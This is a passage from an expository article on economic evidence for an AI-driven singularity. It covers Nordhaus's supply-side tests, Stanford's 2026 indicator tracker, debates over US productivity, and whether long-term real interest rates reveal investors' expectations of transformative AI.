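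Nordhaus calls the reverse "cost euphoria". An economy might produce only information, whose productivity rises by 10% a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity never rises. Its overall growth is then the average of 10% and zero, weighted by spending. If demand for information is elastic, consumers spend a growing share on it as it gets cheaper, and overall growth climbs towards 10%. Growth cannot exceed 10%, because buying more information does not make information productivity rise faster. A singularity needs feedback in production, where output becomes capital that produces more output.

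Growth accelerates slowly when the fast-improving sector is small. In Nordhaus's example, computers take 2.0% of spending in 2000 and their relative price falls by 10% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would grow to 2.6% after a decade, which is close to what happened. That increase would add about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth.

Nordhaus tested for cost euphoria with American data on up to 90 categories of consumption, going back to 1929. Over the whole period, categories whose relative prices fell tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, as Baumol would have expected, but the resulting drag on growth was only about 0.1% a year. From 1990 to 2013, categories whose relative prices fell tended to gain share instead, though not clearly enough to rule out chance. Among the digital categories, internet access became cheaper and took a rapidly growing share,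 while photographic equipment became cheaper and lost share.

In later work, the economists Jones and Tonetti apply a similar idea to the tasks that make up production. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution among tasks is well below 1, so the slowest tasks act as "weak links". Automation speeds up growth in their model, but very slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit output even when machines do most other tasks.

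### The six tests

Nordhaus applied six tests to the supply side of the economy, where a singularity would have to originate.

| Test | What would point to a singularity | Verdict | Time until singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitution | Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | None given |
| 2. Productivity | Growth speeds up | Negative | None given |
| 3. Capital's share of income | Rises | Positive | About 100 years, give or take 20 |
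| 4. Capital relative to output | Rises at an accelerating rate | Negative | None given |
| 5. Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Positive | More than 100 years |
| 6. Mismeasurement | Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology | Negative | None given |

The elasticity of substitution matters most because it determines whether the model produces a singularity. Nordhaus cites published estimates of 0.7 for American manufacturing and about 1.25 from worldwide data, the latter being the same value as in his simulation. His own estimate for American business from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if he assumes technology has favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. The answer therefore depends on an assumption that is hard to test with the data. Trammell and Korinek, citing later research, say the elasticity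 today is not above 1.

The results for information capital alone were more favourable to a singularity, with an elasticity above 1 over 1929 to 2015 as a whole. But the elasticity for computers was only about 0.6 after 2000, which means their share of the capital stock fell as they became cheaper.

The productivity test gave a clearer result. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, grew fastest in the 1950s and much more slowly after 1970. From 2000 to 2014 it rose by 1.0% a year, with no sign of acceleration. Nordhaus notes that faster productivity growth would not have been specific to a singularity either, since it could have other causes. The lack of acceleration is more informative, because his kind of singularity requires productivity growth to speed up at some point.

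Capital's share of income did rise, by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and almost 0.5 points after 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. The American share was around 40% in 2015, and at Nordhaus's estimated rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100. The date moves by up to 20 years depending on which period he uses to estimate the trend, and he calls the projection "clearly a primitive exercise". If the share rose twice as fast, it would reach 80% before 2060.

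This test is also easy to pass for reasons other than automation. The measure counts all income except pay as capital income, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the earnings of self-employed people. Some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement errors. Capital's share of income matches its importance in production only if markets are competitive. A company that raised its prices because it no longer had rivals would increase the measured share without automating anything.

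The stock of capital, adjusted for quality, should grow ever faster relative to output. Instead, the ratio fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, by 1.2% a year in the 1990s and by 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. The stock of computers did rise relative to output, but the increase slowed from 21% a year in the 1990s to 6% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information capital was too small a part of total capital to make the overall ratio rise.

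Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, grew from less than 5% of private capital in 1960 to about 10% in 2012. At this pace, they would reach 80% in roughly another 140 years. All of the growth after 1990 came from intellectual property, and computers fell from 0.7% of the capital stock to 0.5%.

The last test responds to Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics miss much of the value that Silicon Valley creates. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians underestimated improvements in the technology that airlines buy, the airlines would seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would accelerate. He therefore looked for acceleration outside the technology industries between 1987 and 2014. Productivity growth sped up in a few industries, but he found no general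 pattern. Productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 7.6% a year over the period, far faster than in any other industry he examined, but its growth slowed after 2000.

This method cannot detect benefits that go directly to consumers, such as better phones. Nordhaus treats these as negligible, partly because of an arithmetic mistake in the 2017 revision. Consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of GDP. He assumes that statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by at most 10 percentage points a year, and says this would make them underestimate overall growth by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, a quarter of measured productivity growth from 2000 to 2014. Even an underestimate of this size could not hide growth anywhere near 20% a year.

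### A failed model or a distant singularity

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson commented on an earlier draft and concluded from the tests that the model had failed. He counted four of the draft's six predictions as rejected and added that the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. He still thought the paper set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find a simple economic model of a singularity that fitted the data better.

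The difference between "failed" and "not near" affects whether the tests are still useful. If the elasticity is above 1, the model describes the economy, and slow changes in the statistics mean that a singularity is far away. If it is below 1, the model implies that no singularity is coming, and extrapolating capital's share to 80% makes little sense. The projected date of 2100 is therefore meaningful only if the answer to the first test, which was ambiguous, is actually positive.

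Hanson also noticed that growth accelerates in the model although the rate of innovation never changes. Information capital improves by 10% a year however capable it becomes, so the model leaves out the mechanism behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines speed up the research that improves them. If AI systems began to do research, their rate of improvement could rise well above its historical average, and a forecast based on the old rate would put the singularity too late.

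### Whether past data could show a threshold

A commenter in a GreaterWrong discussion of Nordhaus's paper objected more generally that if machines start to improve themselves only after crossing some threshold of ability, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data". Economic statistics would become strange only after machines had crossed that threshold.

One of Nordhaus's examples shows how this could happen. Labour productivity doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. An economist who studied the change from two pilots to one would see people and machines working together and might reasonably estimate a low elasticity of substitution. That estimate would be right for that period but would not help predict what happens when aircraft no longer need a pilot.

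Trammell and Korinek give a formal example of such a threshold. In their model, robots can do everything that workers do, but firms build none until they are worth the cost. Suppose that a robot able to replace one worker costs $1 million, and that a third of income goes to owners of ordinary equipment. Firms then start to build robots when they have $500,000 of equipment per worker. If they have $250,000 per worker now and that amount grows by 2% a year, they will reach the threshold in about 35 years. Until then, capital's share stays at a third and growth does not accelerate, so Nordhaus's tests would show nothing unusual. Afterwards, growth speeds up and labour's share falls towards zero.

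Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth will probably come eventually, "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent". In their deliberately simple model, a single kind of robot becomes worthwhile for every job at the same moment. The model still suggests that a better warning sign for this kind of transition is the cost of a machine that can do a whole job, compared with the wages it would save.

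Economic history offers some support for sudden change. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, finds that most papers on very long-run growth explain the Industrial Revolution by a structural change. On this view, growth stepped up once and had not been rising beforehand, so tests on the preceding centuries would have been negative right up to the change. Other economists think growth rose more smoothly over thousands of years, and the ancient data are too uncertain to show which view is right. World growth also seems to have increased throughout 1500 to 1900, so even a single step may have taken centuries.

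Davidson also considers the argument that there would be warning signs before explosive growth, according to a summary of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* on GreaterWrong. AI would probably transform some parts of the economy before others, so if explosive growth were close, some sector should already be growing extremely fast. Davidson finds this plausible, but thinks it is mainly evidence against explosive growth before 2050. The argument is weaker if AI transforms AI research first, because that research takes place in a few companies and is a tiny part of national output.

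Nordhaus's negative results should therefore lower the probability of a gradual singularity much more than that of a sudden one. Suppose an observer in 2017 thought there was a 5% chance of a gradual singularity within 20 years and a 5% chance of a sudden one. Suppose also that the chance of negative results was 20% if a gradual singularity was coming, and 90% if a sudden one or none was coming. The results should then lower the observer's probability of a gradual singularity to about 1% and leave that of a sudden one at about 5%.

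## Stanford's monthly tracker of twelve economic indicators

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) applies Nordhaus's approach to newer figures. Every month the lab, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, grades twelve American data series by how strongly each points to an AI-driven transformation of the economy. On 1 July 2026 it graded six series as neutral evidence, four as mild and two as strong, and found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

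The lab's Transformation Tracker uses direct measures of economic impact rather than leading indicators, which the lab considers more speculative. Most of the twelve series would therefore move during or after a transformation, and only the real interest rate is likely to move much earlier.

### What the lab kept, dropped and added

The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information capital's share of all capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which matters most in his model, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also left out productivity growth that the national accounts miss, because few people estimate it regularly. The lab hopes to add this later using its GDP-B project, which tries to measure how much consumers benefit from goods, including free ones.

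It objects to the third one, the ratio of capital to output, because the ratio could move either way. Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year, so the ratio is 3. If firms build $30 of data centres before these produce anything, the ratio rises to 3.3. If better machines later allow $450 of capital to produce $200 a year, it falls to 2.25. Both changes could be part of the same transformation. Nordhaus's quality adjustment removes part of the ambiguity, because it counts better machines as more capital.

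The lab split information capital into three series and added seven others. Two measure growth in output and in output per hour worked. Another is the ten-year real interest rate, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and so save less. Two cover energy, because a rapidly growing stock of machines would probably need much more power even if each machine became more efficient. The lab calls the last two network-adjusted private capital shares.

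### Capital's share along a supply chain

A network-adjusted capital share is the part of each dollar spent on a product that becomes income for owners of capital, whether at the company that sells it or at any supplier in its supply chain. Suppose a company sells a robot for $100 and buys the chips for $40 from its only chip supplier, which buys $10 of materials.

| Firm | Sales | Purchases from suppliers | Wages | Income of capital |
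|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | $100 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| Chip maker | $40 | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Materials supplier | $10 | $0 | $4 | $6 |
| Whole chain | | | $44 | $56 |

Within the robot maker, capital and labour earn equal amounts, so capital's ordinary share is 50%. The network-adjusted share, which covers the whole chain, is 56%. If the robot maker replaced all its workers with machines, its ordinary share would rise to 100%, but the network-adjusted share would rise only to 86%, because the two suppliers would still pay $14 in wages. The network-adjusted share reaches 100% only when nobody in the chain works for pay. For a product such as a robot, this would mean machines could make more machines without people, which the lab calls a full self-replication loop.

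*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses American supply-chain data to estimate how fast such a loop could run. It finds that a fully automated economy, concentrated in the industries that machines need to reproduce themselves, could double in about a year without any other improvement in technology. The estimate assumes full automation, so it doesn't show how close the economy is to that point.

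The lab tracks this share for electronics manufacturing and records the highest share in any industry. The electronics figure is more useful, because an industry with a high share may produce nothing that helps to build machines. For example, most of a dollar of rent goes to the building's owner, but buildings can't construct more buildings. Like the ordinary capital share, this share rises with profits. If the robot maker raised its price to $140 and nothing else changed, the share would rise from 56% to 69%.

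### How the lab grades a series

The lab first transforms each series that is a share, so that equal changes in the odds count equally. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as much as one from 90% to about 93%. The grading has four steps:

1. The lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It also estimates how the series tends to fluctuate around the line, for example whether one high reading usually follows another.
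2. A computer generates many artificial histories with the same trend and the same kind of fluctuations, and fits a new line to each. The lines differ, which shows how uncertain a trend from about 23 years of data is.
3. For each artificial history, the computer simulates values after 2019. They fluctuate around the level that the new line had in 2010, because the lab holds the trend flat from that year instead of extending it.
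4. The lab compares the actual average over the latest year with the simulated ones. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

A forthcoming working paper will describe the method further. The grades on 1 July 2026 were as follows:

| Series | Grade | What the lab observed |
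|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any industry | Neutral | Flat, and below its earlier peak |
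| Growth of primary energy consumption | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at levels of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | Mild | Rising again since the pandemic |
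| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and R&D as a share of private non-residential capital | Strong | Long upward trend continues |

The three series that measure growth in output and productivity, which defines an economic singularity, are all neutral. Of the six series above neutral, four measure the composition of the capital stock or the division of income. Both could change for a long time before growth does, or without growth ever changing.

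### The earlier Takeoff Tracker

The lab launched the page on 10 June as the Takeoff Tracker. The earlier version of *Tracking the economic singularity* had the same twelve series and method, but seven series were graded neutral, three mild and two strong. Only the real interest rate's grade changed between the versions, from neutral to mild, and the lab described the rate in the same words both times. A small rise past the 80th percentile would be enough to explain the change.

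The lab's stated aim changed more than its evidence, which was almost identical in June and July. In June the lab aimed to track explosive economic growth driven by AI, and warned that its indicators were consistent with such growth but did not necessarily prove it was coming. In July it aimed to track transformative AI, with an economy that no longer needs labour to grow as one key example, and it dropped the warning. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last revised on 10 August, uses the new name but still reports the counts for May, which match those of the June version.

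### Chance and the flat baseline

If nothing but random fluctuation had affected the twelve series since 2010, each would still have a 20% chance of a mild or strong grade, and an average of 2.4 would get one. Six did in July. If the series were independent, six or more would get one by chance only about 2% of the time.

But the series are not independent. A boom in data-centre construction can raise both the share of information-processing equipment and growth in electricity generation, and heavy spending on software affects two series. If the twelve series moved as six independent pairs, the chance of six or more good grades would be about 10%, and larger groups would raise it further. So the count is weak evidence that anything unusual has happened, and it cannot show that AI was the cause.

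The flat baseline is a bigger problem for the two strong grades. Suppose a share of income has risen by half a percentage point a year since 1997 and continues at that pace. By 2026 it is 8 points above its 2010 level. If random fluctuations would exceed 3 points only 5% of the time, the lab would grade the rise as strong evidence, although the trend had not changed. The series would have passed the threshold before 2020, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

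The lab chose this baseline so that persistent trends would count as evidence and a series that had been falling would have to recover before it earned a good grade. There is a case for counting persistent trends, because capital's share rises for decades in Nordhaus's model before growth takes off. The recovery requirement applies to information-processing equipment, whose share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only recently recovered.

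A trend that began before modern AI would probably have continued without it. Suppose capital's share had a 95% chance of continuing to rise if a transformation had begun and an 80% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so an observer who thought there was a 10% chance that a transformation had begun should raise that to just under 12%. The lab calls a series "strong" if it is far above its 2010 level, but such a series can still be weak evidence of a transformation. The lab could test for acceleration by comparing each series with its earlier trend extended forward, instead of with a flat baseline. Its descriptions suggest that neither strong series would clearly pass that test, since both continue a long upward trend.

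### Labour's share of income

Labour receives the share of income that capital does not, so the strong grade for capital's share also means that labour's share is still falling. A large enough fall would be an important sign. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains that in the past, societies that accumulated more capital earned lower returns on it, which stopped capital's share from exploding. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, and his co-author Patel have argued that this effect would weaken once machines could easily replace workers.

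A national share cannot show where the replacement is happening. The preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between AI use across the economy and AI companies' use of AI to produce more AI. Both can raise capital's share, but only the first would spread productivity gains widely. A few companies make most of the investment in leading models, so their profits can dominate the figures.

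Cloud computing also makes it harder to see which industries are automating. If a bank buys servers and software to do the work of its clerks, the income from them counts as the bank's capital income. If it rents the same service from a cloud provider, the national accounts usually treat the rent as an everyday expense, and the income appears in the provider's industry. Automation in banking then looks like a boom in software. Bontadini and colleagues think statisticians should reassign part of these payments to the industries that use the services.

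A companion dashboard from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment in more detail, using payroll records from ADP for a fixed group of 25,000 American firms. Since the release of ChatGPT, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, so a steep fall in their employment barely affects the total.

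Economists disagree about whether AI caused this fall. The research note cites Lambert and Schindler, who find that remote work can explain the decline in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar patterns by age in Denmark, but changes within firms were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged staff to use AI.

### The dispute over American productivity

In February 2026, four months before the tracker appeared, Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarises his argument. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters estimated that output was growing at 3.7% a year in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about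 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He believed that companies had finished the early stage of adopting AI, when reorganisation holds measured productivity down, and were starting to benefit.

The job revision explains only a small part of the increase. It removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of nearly 160 million, which would raise the year's growth in output per worker by about a quarter of a percentage point. The 3.7% figure was a running estimate for a single quarter, and statisticians often revise such estimates. Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

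The neutral grades from Brynjolfsson's lab in June and July do not necessarily contradict him. He compared 2025 with a slow decade, while the tracker's baseline uses data back to 1997, including the productivity boom around the turn of the century. If the baseline for labour productivity were 2% and one-year averages typically deviated from it by 1.2 points, the 80th percentile would be about 3%. Growth of 2.7% would then be neutral, even if it were well above the previous decade's average.

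Other economists disagreed about whether anything had changed and whether AI was responsible. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Ma also reports that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics agreed with Brynjolfsson, because output in information and communication industries had risen while employment in them fell. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objected that much of the growth in output could come from building AI infrastructure, with no gain yet from using AI. It also noted that Brynjolfsson had co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

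The timing of the upturn is another reason for doubt. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues likewise date an acceleration in American labour productivity to after 2017. They attribute about half of it to the production and use of software, so digital technology may have raised productivity without much help from the newest AI models.

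In a later analysis reported by Inc. Russia, Slok remained unconvinced. Output per hour was growing by 2% to 3% a year, much as in earlier decades, but total factor productivity growth was close to zero at the end of 2025. If both figures are right, workers produced more mainly because they had more equipment, which fits The Decoder's objection. Slok also found that inflation-adjusted revenue per employee at the seven largest technology companies rose from about $570,000 in early 2023 to $780,000 in the third quarter of 2026. At the other S&P 500 companies, revenue per employee stayed between $500,000 and $530,000.

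Productivity can rise sharply in one occupation while national figures stay flat. Mukherjee, in *The AI productivity boom has begun*, describes research that used stock prices to estimate how much investors thought AI had improved software engineering. By the end of 2025, the estimate was equivalent to a permanent productivity gain of 32.6%. If programmers' work accounted for 2% of national output, such a gain would raise output by about 0.7%, which would be hard to see in the statistics if spread over three years.

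Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official statistics understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they omit value that Nvidia creates by designing chips that are made and sold abroad. Adding 0.3 points would bring output growth closer to a mild grade, though a fair comparison would also require correcting the data from before 2019.

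Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey make a much larger adjustment in estimates that Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) reproduces. They value the American AI sector's output at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP, but estimate that it grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. The adjustment counts a more capable model as a larger quantity of output. A 27-fold increase by this measure need not mean 27 times as much useful work, because customers may have few tasks that need the extra ability.

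Brynjolfsson has called for preparation even though his lab's indicators show no decisive change yet. In *We Must Act Now*, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab on 13 July 2026, he and three other organisers announced a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The statement is a forecast, so it is compatible with the current data.

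## The level of long-term real interest rates

The ten-year real interest rate, which the Stanford lab graded as mild evidence, depends on what savers and borrowers expect, so it could move well before a transformation. Anyone can calculate it from the price of inflation-linked government bonds (TIPS in the United States). The amount these bonds repay rises with consumer prices, so their yield is a return on top of inflation.

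In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that long-term real interest rates would rise if investors came to expect transformative AI. People have little reason to save for 20 years from now if they expect to be far richer by then, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If either belief spread, people would save less and borrow more, which would push rates up. Higher rates could therefore signal either outcome, whether the takeoff is slow or fast, as long as the outcome comes before long-term bonds mature. They expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), whose latest version dates from June 2026.

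### From beliefs about growth to an interest rate

The argument rests on a standard result in economics, the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written out separately, it is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth of consumption)

Impatience is the discount people apply to a benefit just because it comes a year later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

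An extreme case from the post shows how extinction risk raises interest rates. A borrower thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year and expects an unchanged income otherwise. A $10 loan at zero interest then costs $5 on average, because half the time nobody is left to repay it. Borrowing is a bargain until the interest rate reaches 100%. When the yearly extinction risk is small, each percentage point of it adds about one percentage point to the rate.

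To show the effect of growth, Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% and aversion to uneven consumption at 1. The real rate is then 3% if everyone knows that consumption will grow by 2% a year, and 31% if everyone knows that it will grow by 30% a year.

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, so a more useful example uses probabilities. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth is about to jump to 30% a year for decades, and a 90% chance that it stays at 2%. Expected growth is 4.8% a year, and the formula gives a real rate of 5.8%. This is too high, especially for long bonds, because it ignores how much a dollar will matter in each case. After 30 years, people would be 1.8 times as rich as today with 2% growth, and about 2,600 times as rich with 30% growth. If slow growth were certain, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years would be worth 41 cents today. A 10% chance of fast growth,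 after which an extra dollar would hardly matter, lowers the price by about a tenth, to 37 cents, and raises the yield only from 3.0% to 3.4%. A one-year bond would yield 5.3%.

Chow and colleagues allow for this in a fuller model where AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, it has a 15% chance of killing everyone and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30%. Without AI, the model's 30-year real rate is 2.8%. Their main case uses forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.

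| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's forecast) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

How the transition ends has little effect on long-term rates. In the main case, raising the chance that AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because a dollar would be worth nothing if everyone were dead and almost nothing if people were thousands of times richer.

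The date when investors expect AI matters much more. Investors who expected it within a decade would push rates far outside their normal range, but the rise of half a percentage point from a 10% chance of AI by 2043 would be hard to detect, because that is a small move for a bond yield. *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the German financial site aktiencheck, reports that the American ten-year real yield rose by a quarter of a point in four trading days that November, as traders prepared for the Federal Reserve to tighten policy.

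### Evidence that rates follow growth

Earlier statistical studies found only a modest or even negative relation between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attributed this to how most of those studies measured real rates, by subtracting an uncertain estimate of expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They instead used yields on inflation-linked bonds, with data for the United Kingdom since 1985, Canada since 1991, Australia since 1995 and the United States since 1999. Higher yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

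The 2023 paper added professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries and found similar results. It also tried to separate cause from coincidence, for example by examining how rates responded when unusually valuable patents raised expectations of growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the 2026 version again finds a positive relation across countries between long-term real rates and both the growth that forecasters expected and the growth that followed.

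These data contain less information than the number of points suggests, because the ten-year periods overlap and the four countries tend to boom and slump together. None of the four has ever grown at anything like 30% a year, so the relation might not hold at the growth rates that matter here. Within its normal range, it predicts modest growth. The American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 corresponded to growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade. On the same fitted line, the November 2026 rate of 2.8% would correspond to a little under 4%.

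There are no comparable data for extinction, so Chow and colleagues studied people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS therapy reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the claim that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't directly show how interest rates would respond, because rates depend on everyone's combined behavior.

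### Far-off AI or mistaken investors

Long-term real rates were low when the post appeared. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating it and anyone who recognized this could make a great deal of money.

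Chow and colleagues estimated the possible profit at about $1 trillion. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt, and each one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would lower its value by about 4%. If rates rose by three points at every maturity, holders would lose about $2 trillion, slightly more than half of it on bonds maturing in more than ten years. Chow and colleagues doubted that professional traders would overlook so large a profit, so they leaned towards the first possibility. They also recalled that after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, an economist identified lithium as the bomb's secret ingredient from a 461% jump in the share prices of lithium producers.

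The lithium case is a weak precedent because some people already knew the answer, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Investors can also make large mistakes about more ordinary things, such as the path of interest rates. Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High* quotes a market commentary from autumn 2026 that says traders went from expecting at least one percentage point of rate cuts by mid-2027 to expecting 1.25 points of increases, all within nine months. A market can make such mistakes and still be efficient, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the error. Its prices would then be the best available guess about AI, but still not a very good one.

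A bet against long-term bonds at the end of 2022 would have done well. The 30-year real rate has since risen by about 1.6 points, enough to cut roughly 30% from the price of a bond fund as sensitive to long-term rates as the one the post suggested betting against. But the same rise in rates would have made the bet profitable whatever its cause.

A third possibility is that investors expect transformative AI but rates stay low because the two are less closely linked than the formula implies. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of whether prices are right is also a test of the model that defines the right price.

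### Real rates in late 2026

On 23 November 2026, the ten-year US real interest rate was 2.78% and the 30-year rate was 3.19%, according to another article in aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* series (2026). The ten-year rate had risen by about one percentage point in a year. Four days earlier, the Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), also from aktiencheck, describes as the highest auction result since July 2002.

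Long-term real interest rates are high by recent standards but have been higher. The ten-year rate reached 4.41% in January 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom. In Chow and colleagues' model, the 30-year rate would rise to about 9% if investors put a 50% probability on AI arriving by 2032.

Several other causes could explain the rise. American inflation was 3.8% in October, and traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its policy rate in December. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, attributes the rise to fear of inflation and the large amount of new government debt. He also says the Federal Reserve bought a large part of the small market for inflation-linked bonds during the pandemic, which pushed the 30-year real yield down to −0.6% at the end of 2021. If he is right, part of the later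 rise only reversed this effect, and the negative yields from early 2022 that Chow and colleagues cited were already a poor guide to investors' expectations.

*Structural rise in real interest rates* (Thiagarajan, Im and colleagues, 2026), written for the investment firm State Street, links the rise to a shrinking premium that investors pay for the safety of American government bonds. The data provider Haver Analytics objects to purely American explanations because other countries show a similar pattern.

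AI could also raise rates without anyone expecting a singularity. Asianet Newsable lists corporate borrowing during the AI boom among the pressures on bonds. A company that borrows to build data centres competes for savings today, whether or not consumption grows unusually fast in 2040. The same article reports that Barclays thought bond prices did not yet reflect the possibility of sustained productivity growth. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

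*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) is the most careful attempt to divide the rise among its possible causes. Christensen and Rudebusch study the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed, which by many estimates has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around each piece of important news. News about taxes, spending and deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise, which they think is probably an overestimate. The natural rate fell around AI news, as bond yields in general did around the release of new AI models. Federal Reserve meetings explained none of the rise, which they call "a puzzle".

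The data stop at the end of 2025, so they miss the steep increase of 2026. The method would also miss any belief that changed gradually between the chosen dates. Still, the result makes it hard to say with confidence that either public debt or AI is the main cause.

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Governor Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity, and he expects AI to increase investment and reduce saving. Chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep interest rates lower.

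### Why rates might stay low anyway

One objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not really one thing. It can bring new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who expects only more food and bigger houses in 2045 may see little point in saving for them, but someone who expects a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to life has an excellent reason to save, because a dollar in 2045 will buy something no dollar can buy now. According to Andrews and Farboodi, an appendix to the 2026 version of the paper concedes that models with a growing variety of goods can combine fast growth with flat or falling rates. The historical evidence partly answers this objection, since new goods such as mobile phones and cancer drugs appeared throughout the past 40 years and real rates still tended to be higher before faster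 growth.

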